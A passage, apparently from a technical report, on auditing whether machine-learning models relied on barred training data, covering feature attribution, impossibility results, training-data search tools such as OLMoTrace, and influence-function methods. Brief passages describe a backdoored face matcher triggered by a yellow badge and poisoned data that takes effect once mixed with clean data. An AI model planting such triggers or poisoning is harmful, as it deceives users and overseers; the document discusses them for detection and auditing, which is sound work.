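In the licensed set, the first example fixes the weight of a at 3 and the second fixes the weight of b at 1. In the barred set, twice the weight of a must equal 6 and three times the weight of b must equal 3, which gives the same weights. The two models agree on every input, so trying more inputs or other baselines will not tell them apart.

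The argument holds for models of any size. An attribution method computes its scores from the model's function, the input and the baseline. If the input and baseline are fixed, training data can affect the scores only through the function, and different training sets can produce the same function. A company that trained on both sets together would also get 3a + b, and would get it again if it retrained without the barred set. Its model would not depend on the barred data, but the company would still have used that data, and an order worded like Everalbum's would still apply.

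If an auditor uses each model's own training set as the baseline, the scores differ, but only because of the file that someone supplied as a reference. The average input is (0.5, 0.5) in the licensed set and (1, 1.5) in the barred one, so the scores at (2, 1) become 4.5 and 0.5 for the first model, and 3 and −0.5 for the second. A company that trained on the barred set and uploaded the licensed one would get 4.5 and 0.5, the same scores as the first model.

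Large networks trained on different data rarely compute exactly the same function, so their attribution scores usually differ a little. To interpret the difference, the auditor needs a *reference model*, one similar to the audited model but not trained on the suspect data. With one, she can compare the two models' predictions directly, and the attributions add little.

Even when attribution scores reveal a fault, its cause may lie in training data that the scores don't describe. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, discuss a model that wrongly predicts a low income for an unmarried woman. Standard tools attribute the error to her gender and marital status. But the bias comes mainly from training data that recorded household income, which made married men look like high earners. Nobody could discover this from the woman's own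 record. Google Cloud acknowledges in its own product documentation that attributions can leave a developer unsure "whether an issue arises from the model or from the data".

### What the scores can reveal

Attribution is most useful when the barred material is a field in the input. For example, a lender's contract with a data broker might bar the lender from using a "recently divorced" field in credit decisions. If that field gets clearly non-zero scores across many applications, the model is relying on it. If the lender has deleted the field, high scores for a recent change of surname may point to a *proxy*, a permitted field that carries much of the same information. According to Fiddler, fields that share information split the attribution between them, so the auditor should check the combined score of related fields as well as each field's own score.

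Attribution can also help confirm a poisoning attack. Say an attacker has trained a face matcher to accept anyone who wears a certain yellow badge. An auditor who suspects the badge can photograph people with and without it and check whether the attribution scores concentrate on it when the model accepts the wrong person. If she does not know the trigger, her test photographs will probably not contain it, so the method will have nothing to highlight.

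Occasionally a highlighted feature gives an auditor a lead to a particular training file. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) cites a model that associated pink backgrounds with Tony Blair because a single training photograph showed him against one. An auditor holding a barred photograph with that background would have good reason to look further, though the model could have learned the same association from a licensed picture of the same event.

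A feature attribution score of zero doesn't show that the training data was untainted. The most common reason is that no input field represents the taint. For example, a lender may have used stolen repayment records to train a model whose only inputs are income and debt. The stolen records shaped the weights on both inputs, but neither input indicates that the records were stolen.

Completeness can also require a score of zero for a feature to which the model is highly sensitive. Suppose an insurer's model uses only a driver's age and predicts a 10% risk of an accident at ages 20 and 80, but 4% at 50. For an 80-year-old driver and a baseline age of 20, the score for age must equal the difference between the two predictions, 10 − 10 = 0, although age determines every prediction. Developers can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

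### Experiments with planted faults

The best-known tests of whether people can find training-data faults this way date from 2020 and 2022. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted animal-free pictures of sky and forest with 97% accuracy.

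The researchers then produced heat maps with fifteen attribution methods and compared each with a map of the right answer, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. All fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a lenient version of the right answer. Against a strict version, which put all the credit on the background and none on the animal, thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two below 0.1. Someone who knew where to look could see the planted fault in most of the maps.

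Wrong labels changed the maps much less. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was 0.73–0.99 for every method. An investigator looking for records an attacker had relabelled would therefore see a similar map whether or not the label was wrong. According to Adebayo, scores for training examples are better at finding wrong labels.

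Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw each model's predictions and heat maps and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend it for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. Participants mostly rejected the model trained on wrong labels because they could see its predictions were wrong, so its low ratings are not good evidence that the heat maps helped.

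An auditor may not know what the fault looks like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three misleading signals: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on every image of a child before puberty. They counted a model as relying on a signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the matching class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for all three signals.

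The table shows how similar each method's heat maps for tagged images are to a map that puts all the credit on the tag. Ideally, the similarity would be high for models that rely on the tag and low for normal models.

| Method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: normal model | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
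| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The false alarms are the worst result. With the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the model that ignored it than in the model that relied on it. A highlighted tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows what a normal model's map looks like. The methods were less reliable still with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

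Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned only some participants about possible misleading signals. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty models a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned, compared with 4 for participants who saw no explanations. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2, had been warned and used a different kind of tool, which measures reliance on a concept that the user names in advance.

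*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation expose unknown signals, and argues that some may be effective. But an explanation can contain a detectable difference that a person looking at it would miss, so the paper doesn't settle the doubts that the user studies raised. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a specific signal to use inputs that contain it and compute scores for the class it is tied to.

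### Impossibility results and the replies to them

Theoretical work has found limits that apply to many more methods than those that produced the false alarms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods with two properties, completeness and *linearity*. Linearity here means that if a model's output is the sum of separate functions, one for each field, then a field's score depends only on that field's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

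The theorem concerns someone who uses such scores to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a field. *Sensitivity* is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and *specificity* is the chance of correctly reporting none. Both refer to the worst case over all the models under consideration. For families of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

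A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and using the scores is not guaranteed to do better. The proof is similar to the insurance example. Because completeness ties the scores to the model's prediction at a distant baseline, one can give a score any desired value by changing the model's predictions far from the input, without changing its behaviour near the input.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

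The theorem does not apply to linear models. For the model 3a + b, the auditor can work out the weights exactly from the scores at (2, 1), but still can't tell which dataset the company used, because many datasets could have produced the same function. Better attribution methods could overcome the limits that the theorem describes, but they would not solve this problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. They calculate that, with about 20,000 queries, a test of whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a prediction would have over 90% sensitivity and perfect specificity. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the prediction can change. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method suits an auditor who already suspects a small region.

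Others have tried to repair attribution itself. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They drop completeness and build scores from very simple functions, each equal to 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version, a field's score is the model's average prediction when that field is held at its real value and the others vary. Every method in their framework is a weighted average (an integral) of the model's function, so it gives no more information about the training data than that function does.

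*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that for families of models flexible enough to fit any finite set of points, most explanations of a single prediction don't narrow down what the model might predict elsewhere. They do for small decision trees, which can give only a few different answers. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar result for *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the input that would reverse the decision. These also rule out nothing about the model's other predictions without a guarantee about how it treats nearby inputs.

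The most useful recent result for audits concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be all of the following:

- faithful to each model
- stable when someone retrains the model
- complete, in the sense of ranking every pair of features

If two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. Any fixed ranking will then be wrong about one of the models unless it declares a tie, so a ranking that matches each model has to change between them. Researchers checked the proof of this result by computer.

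One example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If developers retrain it twenty times on the same data with different random starting points, each feature can rank first about half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets. In gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, the feature chosen first can score up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as an equally informative feature, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, its score can be nearly three times as high.

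Given these results, a change in feature attributions after retraining is weak evidence that a model depended on a barred dataset. If a company retrains its model without the dataset and the most important feature changes from income to debt, removing the data may have caused the change, but so could a new random seed. Searches for proxies have the same problem, because a proxy is by definition correlated with another variable.

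Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models brings the rate of reversals below 1%, but it leaves equivalent features tied. The auditor would need the training data and code to retrain the models, and if she had them, she could check directly for the barred dataset.

### Monitoring shifts in explanations

Platforms can also track attributions over time. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labelled Truth Data*, Mougan Navarro (2025) defines *explanation shift* as a statistical difference between the attributions for training data and for new data. The method is meant for use before anyone knows whether the model's new predictions are correct.

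Explanation shift can reveal changes that ordinary drift measures miss, and it can leave out changes in inputs the model doesn't use. In the earlier example of 3a + b, with a baseline of (0, 0), if a typical customer's a falls by 1 while b rises by 3, the prediction stays the same, but the score for a falls by 3 and the score for b rises by 3. If customers instead change only in a third field that the model doesn't use, an input monitor may raise an alarm even though no score has changed.

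Mougan Navarro reports that this makes explanation shift a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than methods based on the data alone. The thesis also uses attributions to compare social groups. A second model, the "inspector", predicts each person's group from the attribution scores alone. If its predictions are no better than chance, the test provides no evidence that the first model treats the groups differently.

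The comparison uses training data only as inputs to the finished model. A shift indicates that new cases differ from the training cases in ways that affect the model, which can happen whether or not the developer had permission to use the training data.

Stored attributions may still help an auditor check a claim of retraining. She can run the same inputs through the new model, with the same baseline, and compare its integrated-gradients scores with the old ones. Because training is partly random, a retrained neural network should give slightly different scores. If the old and new scores match to many decimal places, the company has probably put the old model back into service.

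## Searching the training data for similar examples and matching text

Some tools search the training data for items that resemble a model's output. Unlike feature attribution, they give an auditor files to examine. The search measures only similarity, so the closest match may not be the source of the output.

### Nearest neighbours in Vertex AI

The *example-based explanations* in Vertex AI return stored items that a model treats as similar to a given input. A neural network processes an input in a series of steps called layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the previous one into new numbers. Google Cloud's *Configure example-based explanations* describes how to search with these numbers:

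1. **Choose a layer.** The customer names the layer whose output will represent each item. Developers often pick the one just before the final answer, and Google Cloud recommends trying several.
2. **Turn items into vectors.** The software runs each item through the model and stores the chosen layer's output, a list of numbers called a *vector* or embedding.
3. **Index the dataset.** The software sorts the vectors into groups so that it can search them quickly. This can take several hours.
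4. **Return the nearest neighbours.** The software computes a vector for the new input and looks for the stored vectors closest to it.

One measure of closeness is the squared distance between vectors u and v:

distance = sum over positions i of (u_i − v_i)².

The squared distance between the vectors (2, 5) and (3, 3), for example, is 1 + 4 = 5. The customer gets back a list of item numbers and distances. A distance of 383.8, as in one of Google's samples, means little until someone compares it with the distances between other items.

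Sigler's *Vertex AI Example-based Explanations improve ML via explainability* describes a Google image classifier that mistook a bird for a plane. The bird was a dark silhouette, and so were the training images nearest to it. Of the 20 nearest neighbours, 15 were planes and five were birds, and the training data contained only one dark silhouette of a bird. Google concluded that the classifier needed more training images of birds in dark silhouette.

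Suppose the model should not have been trained on the plane silhouettes. The search would show that the model represents the bird much as it represents those pictures, but not that it depends on them, because a version trained only on licensed pictures of planes might make the same mistake.

The neighbours a search returns may not come from the training data. Google says they typically do, but the customer supplies the dataset to index and can add items later without changing the model. A trained model can compute a vector for any picture, including one it never trained on, and a good face matcher gives similar vectors to any two photos of the same person. If an auditor indexes OkCupid's photos and searches with a new picture of a user, that user's OkCupid photo will probably be the top result whether or not the developer trained the model on it.

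A company can also keep barred photos out of the results by leaving them out of the index or by using tags to exclude them from a search. Even if the company hides nothing, a search can miss the closest item because the software by default looks through only 5% of the groups in the index. An auditor should build the index herself from the training files and compare the input with every item.

Google's tool supports TensorFlow models that can output vectors, but not decision trees or models built with PyTorch or XGBoost. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, which includes the tool, in March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. The suggested alternatives, SHAP and LIME, are open-source libraries for feature attribution, so they do not replace the search for similar examples. An auditor who has a neural network's weights and training data can carry out the same four steps with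 other software.

### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes the training data of its Olmo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of this data for word-for-word matches with a model's response. For the largest model in the paper, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

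The search relies on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, the software can find a phrase by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeating. About 40 rounds are enough to search trillions of tokens.

The sorted list also gives the longest match in a single lookup. Suppose a response contains "the cat sat on a hat", and the training data contains "the cat sat by the door" and "the cat sat on a mat". The response's phrase falls between the other two alphabetically. The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, and here it is "the cat sat on a". The software repeats the lookup starting at each token in the response, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

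OLMoTrace keeps only the most distinctive matches. It scores each match by multiplying the overall frequencies of its tokens and keeps those with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens in the response. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, this took 4.46 seconds on average. Ai2 later connected the tool to its Olmo 3 models, whose main training set has 5.9 trillion tokens, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025).

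These limits keep the display readable, but they can hide the document an auditor is looking for. If 500 training documents contain a phrase and only one of them is barred, the barred one has a 2% chance of being among the ten shown. Matches also stop at the end of a sentence, so a copied page shows up as separate fragments. An auditor with access to the index should search it directly for passages from the barred document.

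Liu, Blanton and colleagues say that users should not treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior director at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause". She added that the connection makes intuitive sense when the model has seen the text in training.

### Ranking documents by keywords

OLMoTrace puts the documents it finds in order with *BM25*, a standard formula that search engines use to score how well a document matches a query. It rewards shared words, especially rare ones:

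score of D = sum over query words w of rarity(w) × f × (k + 1) / [f + k × (1 − b + b × L)].

Here f is the number of times w occurs in document D, and L is D's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are often 1.5 and 0.75. In one common version, a word found in only one of 1,000 documents has a rarity of about 6.5, and a word found in half of them about 0.7. Each further occurrence of a word adds less to the score. In a document of average length, ten occurrences count only 2.2 times as much as one. Each occurrence also counts less in a longer document, because longer documents contain more words.

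A high BM25 score mostly indicates a shared topic. With Ai2's final settings, GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the conversation. The rest were off topic or too general.

The choice of query also affects the results. OLMoTrace includes the user's prompt, which slightly improved relevance in Ai2's tests. *DebugLM* (2026) describes comparing model responses with five candidate training sets, leaving out the prompts so that they wouldn't dominate the scores. Leaving out the prompt is safer for an audit, because otherwise an auditor who quotes a barred article in her question may find the article simply because she quoted it.

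### A test with invented articles

The same fact may appear in thousands of real training documents, so it is hard to tell whether a search has found the right source. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), a Microsoft study published in May, avoided this problem by using invented facts. Its test collection, FakeWiki, has 3,537 made-up Wikipedia-style articles. The researchers asked nine open language models questions about the articles and tested how well different methods could find the article that supported each answer.

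The researchers designed FakeWiki to make word matching unreliable. It includes paraphrases that keep an article's facts but change its wording, and "anti-documents" that stay on the same topic but leave out the fact needed for the answer. They also altered the questions in four ways inspired by *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules.

The study compared eleven existing search methods with two new ones:

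- **SteerFuse** combines a vector search with an estimate of how much an article's internal representation would raise the model's probability of giving that answer. It needs no extra training.
- **ScoringModel** is a small network that the researchers trained on answers whose sources they knew. The training moved each answer's vector towards the right article and away from wrong ones, including anti-documents.

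The table shows how often the right article was among a method's top ten, as a percentage averaged over the nine models.

| Type of question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
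| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The first column overstates how well the existing methods would work in an audit, because it uses whichever of the eleven did best for each model and type of question. An auditor would have to choose a method without knowing the answers. The paper's abstract gives a slightly different average, 35.0, for the strongest of seven methods.

MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two texts share, never scored above 0.5%. Picking ten of the 3,537 articles at random would include the right one about 0.3% of the time. The comparison leaves out BM25, a keyword ranking method, so it does not show how well that approach would have worked. Most of SteerFuse's success came from ordinary text search, and combining its two parts raised the score by an average of only two points over the better part alone.

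ScoringModel beat the best existing method in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type, but it missed the right article nearly half the time. Training it also requires answers with known sources, which an auditor investigating a real model may not have. Li and colleagues warn in *DataDignity* that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not proof that the document caused it. A ranking also always puts some document first, even when the true source is missing from the collection.

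### Resemblance and dependence

A training document can closely resemble an output that does not depend on it. The simplest reason is that many phrases are common. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself and running OlmoTrace on the result. One match was the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a document about someone else. None of the documents he saw had anything to do with him.

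The amount of overlap to expect depends on the kind of writing. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the share of models' output made up of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the internet. This share was three to ten times as high for expository writing as for creative writing. Overlap that would be suspicious in a short story may therefore be normal in an encyclopedia entry.

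A model may not depend on a matching document if other documents contain the same text. When an Olmo model stated that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace displayed ten training documents with the same words. Removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. A model may also be able to work out an answer that appears in its training data. Ai2 found the sum 36 + 59 and its answer several times in its own data and suggested to GeekWire that models may be repeating it. But a model that has learned to add would also answer 95. Testing the model on sums that are not in the data would help show whether it is repeating or adding.

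Training examples that influenced an output without resembling it are harder to find, because a search has nothing to match. Even a small change can defeat an exact search, such as when a model copies a program but renames its variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases that uses vectors to find 100 candidates, then compares fingerprints computed from short runs of characters. In a test on 100,000 pieces of code with some names replaced, the method did up to 5.4% better than fingerprints alone on fragments of 60 tokens or more. The researchers left out code that does the same job in a different way, because it may draw on many sources and have no single original.

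A model's skills and style can depend on whole categories of text. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) used estimates of influence to trace the social reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to broad regions of its training data, such as literature. Making the model forget topics with high influence scores hurt its performance on the corresponding test more than making it forget randomly chosen documents from the same topics. Searching the training data for the wording of the model's answers would not reveal that link.

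Decisions leave even less text to match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an Olmo model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. This is probably partly because decisions are usually short, but an auditor interested in the decision would still have almost nothing to search for.

A model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contains no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, identified 50-token passages that a model could complete verbatim when given the first half. They removed every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they also removed passages with partial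 overlaps, the figure fell to about 1%. Near-duplicates and shorter shared fragments explained many of the remaining completions, and others were predictable patterns such as counting.

### When to search first

Search is the best first step when the auditor has the training data and the dispute is about verbatim copying. If a chatbot prints a paragraph from a barred book, the auditor should search the training files for that paragraph and for other distinctive passages from the book that the chatbot has not printed. Finding several long passages is direct evidence that the developer had the text, and the auditor can then use the training records to check whether a run used those files. She should also check where each passage came from, since a famous paragraph may be in the files only because lawful reviews quoted it.

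The search has to include data from every stage of training. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes an Olmo model that wrongly gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its main training data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the date in examples from a later stage, which teaches the model how to respond to users. Ai2 removed content of this kind before training its next model, without having to prove that those examples had caused the mistake.

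If an exact search finds nothing, the auditor should try shorter passages and then a vector search for paraphrases. Researchers are still working on ways to search collections of this size by more than shared words, and *InfiniSearch* (November 2026) is a recent attempt. The auditor also needs the training data of any earlier model that the developer started from.

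## Estimating how much training examples influenced the model

*Training-data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. It includes examples that look nothing like the model's output, whereas a search of the training files finds documents that resemble it. Measuring these contributions directly for a dataset of a million examples would require retraining the model a million times, so most methods use calculus to estimate the effect of retraining.

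### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the *influence function*, a tool from statistics, to estimate how much training examples influenced a model. The influence function uses slopes with respect to the model's parameters, whereas feature attribution uses slopes with respect to the input.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible. The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and at this minimum the average gradient is zero. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters move to θ + Δ, where the slopes must cancel again:

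(average gradient at θ + Δ) + ε × (gradient of z's loss) = 0.

For a small shift, the first term is approximately H × Δ. Here H is the *Hessian*, a table that records how each slope changes as each parameter moves. Solving for Δ gives −ε × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z's loss). Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

shift in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z's loss).

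Multiplying this shift by the gradient of a behaviour f gives the estimated change in f. The behaviour could be the log-probability of a sentence or the activity of one component inside the network. The dependence of f on z is the same number with the sign reversed, because dependence is the value of f for the model trained with z minus its value for the model trained without z.

The mean of a list of numbers is a model with one parameter. For 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)² is the mean, 8. The gradient of the loss for 20 is 8 − 20 = −12, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 20 will shift the mean by −12/5 = −2.4. The true shift is −3, from 8 to 5. The prediction is off because the formula divides by five, although only four numbers remain, but this error would hardly matter with 5,000 numbers.

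Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also found influential images that a similarity search would misjudge. For example, one training image of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image was a 7, because the two images were very different in the model's terms.

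The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Large neural networks usually meet neither condition. Their developers often stop training early, so if an auditor removes one example and continues training, the parameters change mostly because of the extra training, as Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* explains. Researchers can adjust the formula to give a usable answer, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the adjusted score no longer quite estimates the effect of retraining without the example.

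### Groups of examples

Audits usually concern a whole dataset, and adding up the scores of its individual examples can badly understate the dataset's influence. Suppose the list of numbers has a second 20, which raises the mean to 10.

| Removed from 2, 4, 6, 8, 20, 20 | Actual change in the mean | Change the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One 20 | −2 | −1.67 |
| Both 20s | −5 | −3.33 |

Testing one copy at a time understates the combined effect of both, as with the barred archive scraped from two websites. Even perfectly accurate scores would be −2 for each copy, which adds up to only −4.

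Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how serious this problem is for simple classifiers. They built 1,700 groups of related examples from each of five datasets, with each group making up 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained without each group. Summed influence scores usually understated the true effect, sometimes by a lot, but ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of 0.89–0.99 (1 means identical order). The researchers also constructed counterexamples, so an auditor can't assume the order will be right for every model.

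In one case study, which used a dataset of sentence pairs, the number of examples a paid contributor wrote did not correlate with that contributor's influence on the model. So if a company argues that a barred source made up only 2% of its training data, that is weak evidence that its model depends little on the source.

An auditor who doesn't know which group of training examples to test can search for one with Gopher, a system that Pradhan and colleagues built. Gopher looks for groups that fit a short description, such as married men who work under 40 hours a week for the federal government. It scores each group by the share of the model's bias that would disappear if the developer retrained the model without that group. Gopher can estimate this share with a formula that accounts for interactions between examples, but the estimates can still be poor when a group makes up a large part of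 the dataset.

Examples can also strengthen each other's effects. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect by itself can change a model's behaviour once a developer mixes it with clean data. Testing a suspect dataset on its own may therefore miss its effect.

### Scaling up to large models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store. Methods for large models either approximate the Hessian or avoid it.

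**TRAK** compresses each example's gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This produces a much shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves how closely any two gradients align. In one experiment in Yu, Wang and colleagues' *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), it reduced each gradient from 129.9 million numbers to 4,000. TRAK then builds a small substitute for the Hessian from the compressed gradients. TrackStar, a related method, also rescales every compressed gradient to the same magnitude so that a few very large ones don't dominate.

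In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) call random compression the most popular way to handle large models, but point out that storing and loading the results becomes a bottleneck. Storing 4,000 two-byte numbers for each of a billion documents takes eight terabytes.

**EK-FAC** keeps more of the Hessian's structure. It approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately, using two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 256 trillion entries, compared with 32 million in the two tables combined.

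**TracIn** follows the training run. A training step on document d moves the parameters a short way against d's gradient. If an output's loss has a similar gradient, that step also reduces the loss on the output. TracIn computes this effect at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results:

score of d = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × number of steps) × (gradient for the output · gradient for d).

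The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The method requires the checkpoints but no Hessian.

**SOURCE** combines the last two ideas by dividing training into segments and using a formula like the influence function for each one. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, partly to handle training in several stages, which ordinary influence functions do not account for. It is therefore a natural candidate for a model that one company trained and another fine-tuned.

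A more direct approach is to train many models on random subsets of the data and compare the models trained on a given example with those that weren't. This handles duplicates better than removing one example at a time, because some subsets will leave out both copies. It requires so much compute that it is only practical for small models or fine-tuning.

### Checking the scores by retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). It measures how well the method predicts the results of retraining:

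1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each of the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record a behaviour, such as the loss on one test sentence.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded behaviours.

If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the LDS is 0.8. A score of 0 means the predicted order is unrelated to the real one. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a typical test that uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on half of the training text.

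A high LDS is weaker evidence for an audit than it may seem. The test compares only rankings, so a method that always reported half the true effect could still score 1. Random halves of a dataset also differ from each other much less than a dataset differs from the same dataset without one publisher's articles. Finally, an audit concerns one particular model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the LDS measures how well a method works for models of that kind, because the retrained models are new ones.

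Two studies from June 2026 used retraining to test new methods. The first, Min, Chen and Li's *GRASP*, addresses duplicates. GRASP adds up the scores of a subset's members, then applies a penalty for examples that push the model in the same direction. If the vectors u₁ and u₂ represent two documents' pushes on the model, the penalty is proportional to the squared length of u₁ + u₂. For pushes of length 1, that squared length is 4 if the documents are identical and 2 if their pushes are at right angles.

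The researchers trained a language model with 50 million parameters on text from a pool of 10 billion tokens, then retrained it on many subsets. Averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, the LDS was 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for TracIn, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25, the keyword-ranking formula. GRASP still scored highest when they repeated part of the test with three different random seeds. It took about a quarter of a day to set up, compared with 2.2 days for TracIn or TRAK. However, a correlation of 0.361 is modest, and using GRASP requires first tuning the size of its penalty on other retrained models.

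The second study, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues' *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverses the usual question by testing how training on a model's output changes its losses on the training examples. Its method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make a generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. The training examples whose losses differ most between the two copies get the highest scores. DABGO ignores the sign of the difference, so a high score doesn't show whether a document made the output more or less likely.

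Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of literature. They trained each model for one more step on the ten top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. On Wikipedia, the average change was 77.7% for DABGO's choices, 57.0% for BM25's, 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random examples. When they used only the top-ranked example, BM25 did better than DABGO.

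This test measures the effect of adding examples, but an audit is about removing them, so for four texts from the literature model, the researchers also removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples and retrained from scratch. Removing the examples DABGO ranked highest raised the loss on the generated texts more than removing those ranked highest by BM25, TrackStar or a search by text embeddings. This is the right kind of check, but four texts is a very small sample.

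### A benchmark with invented facts

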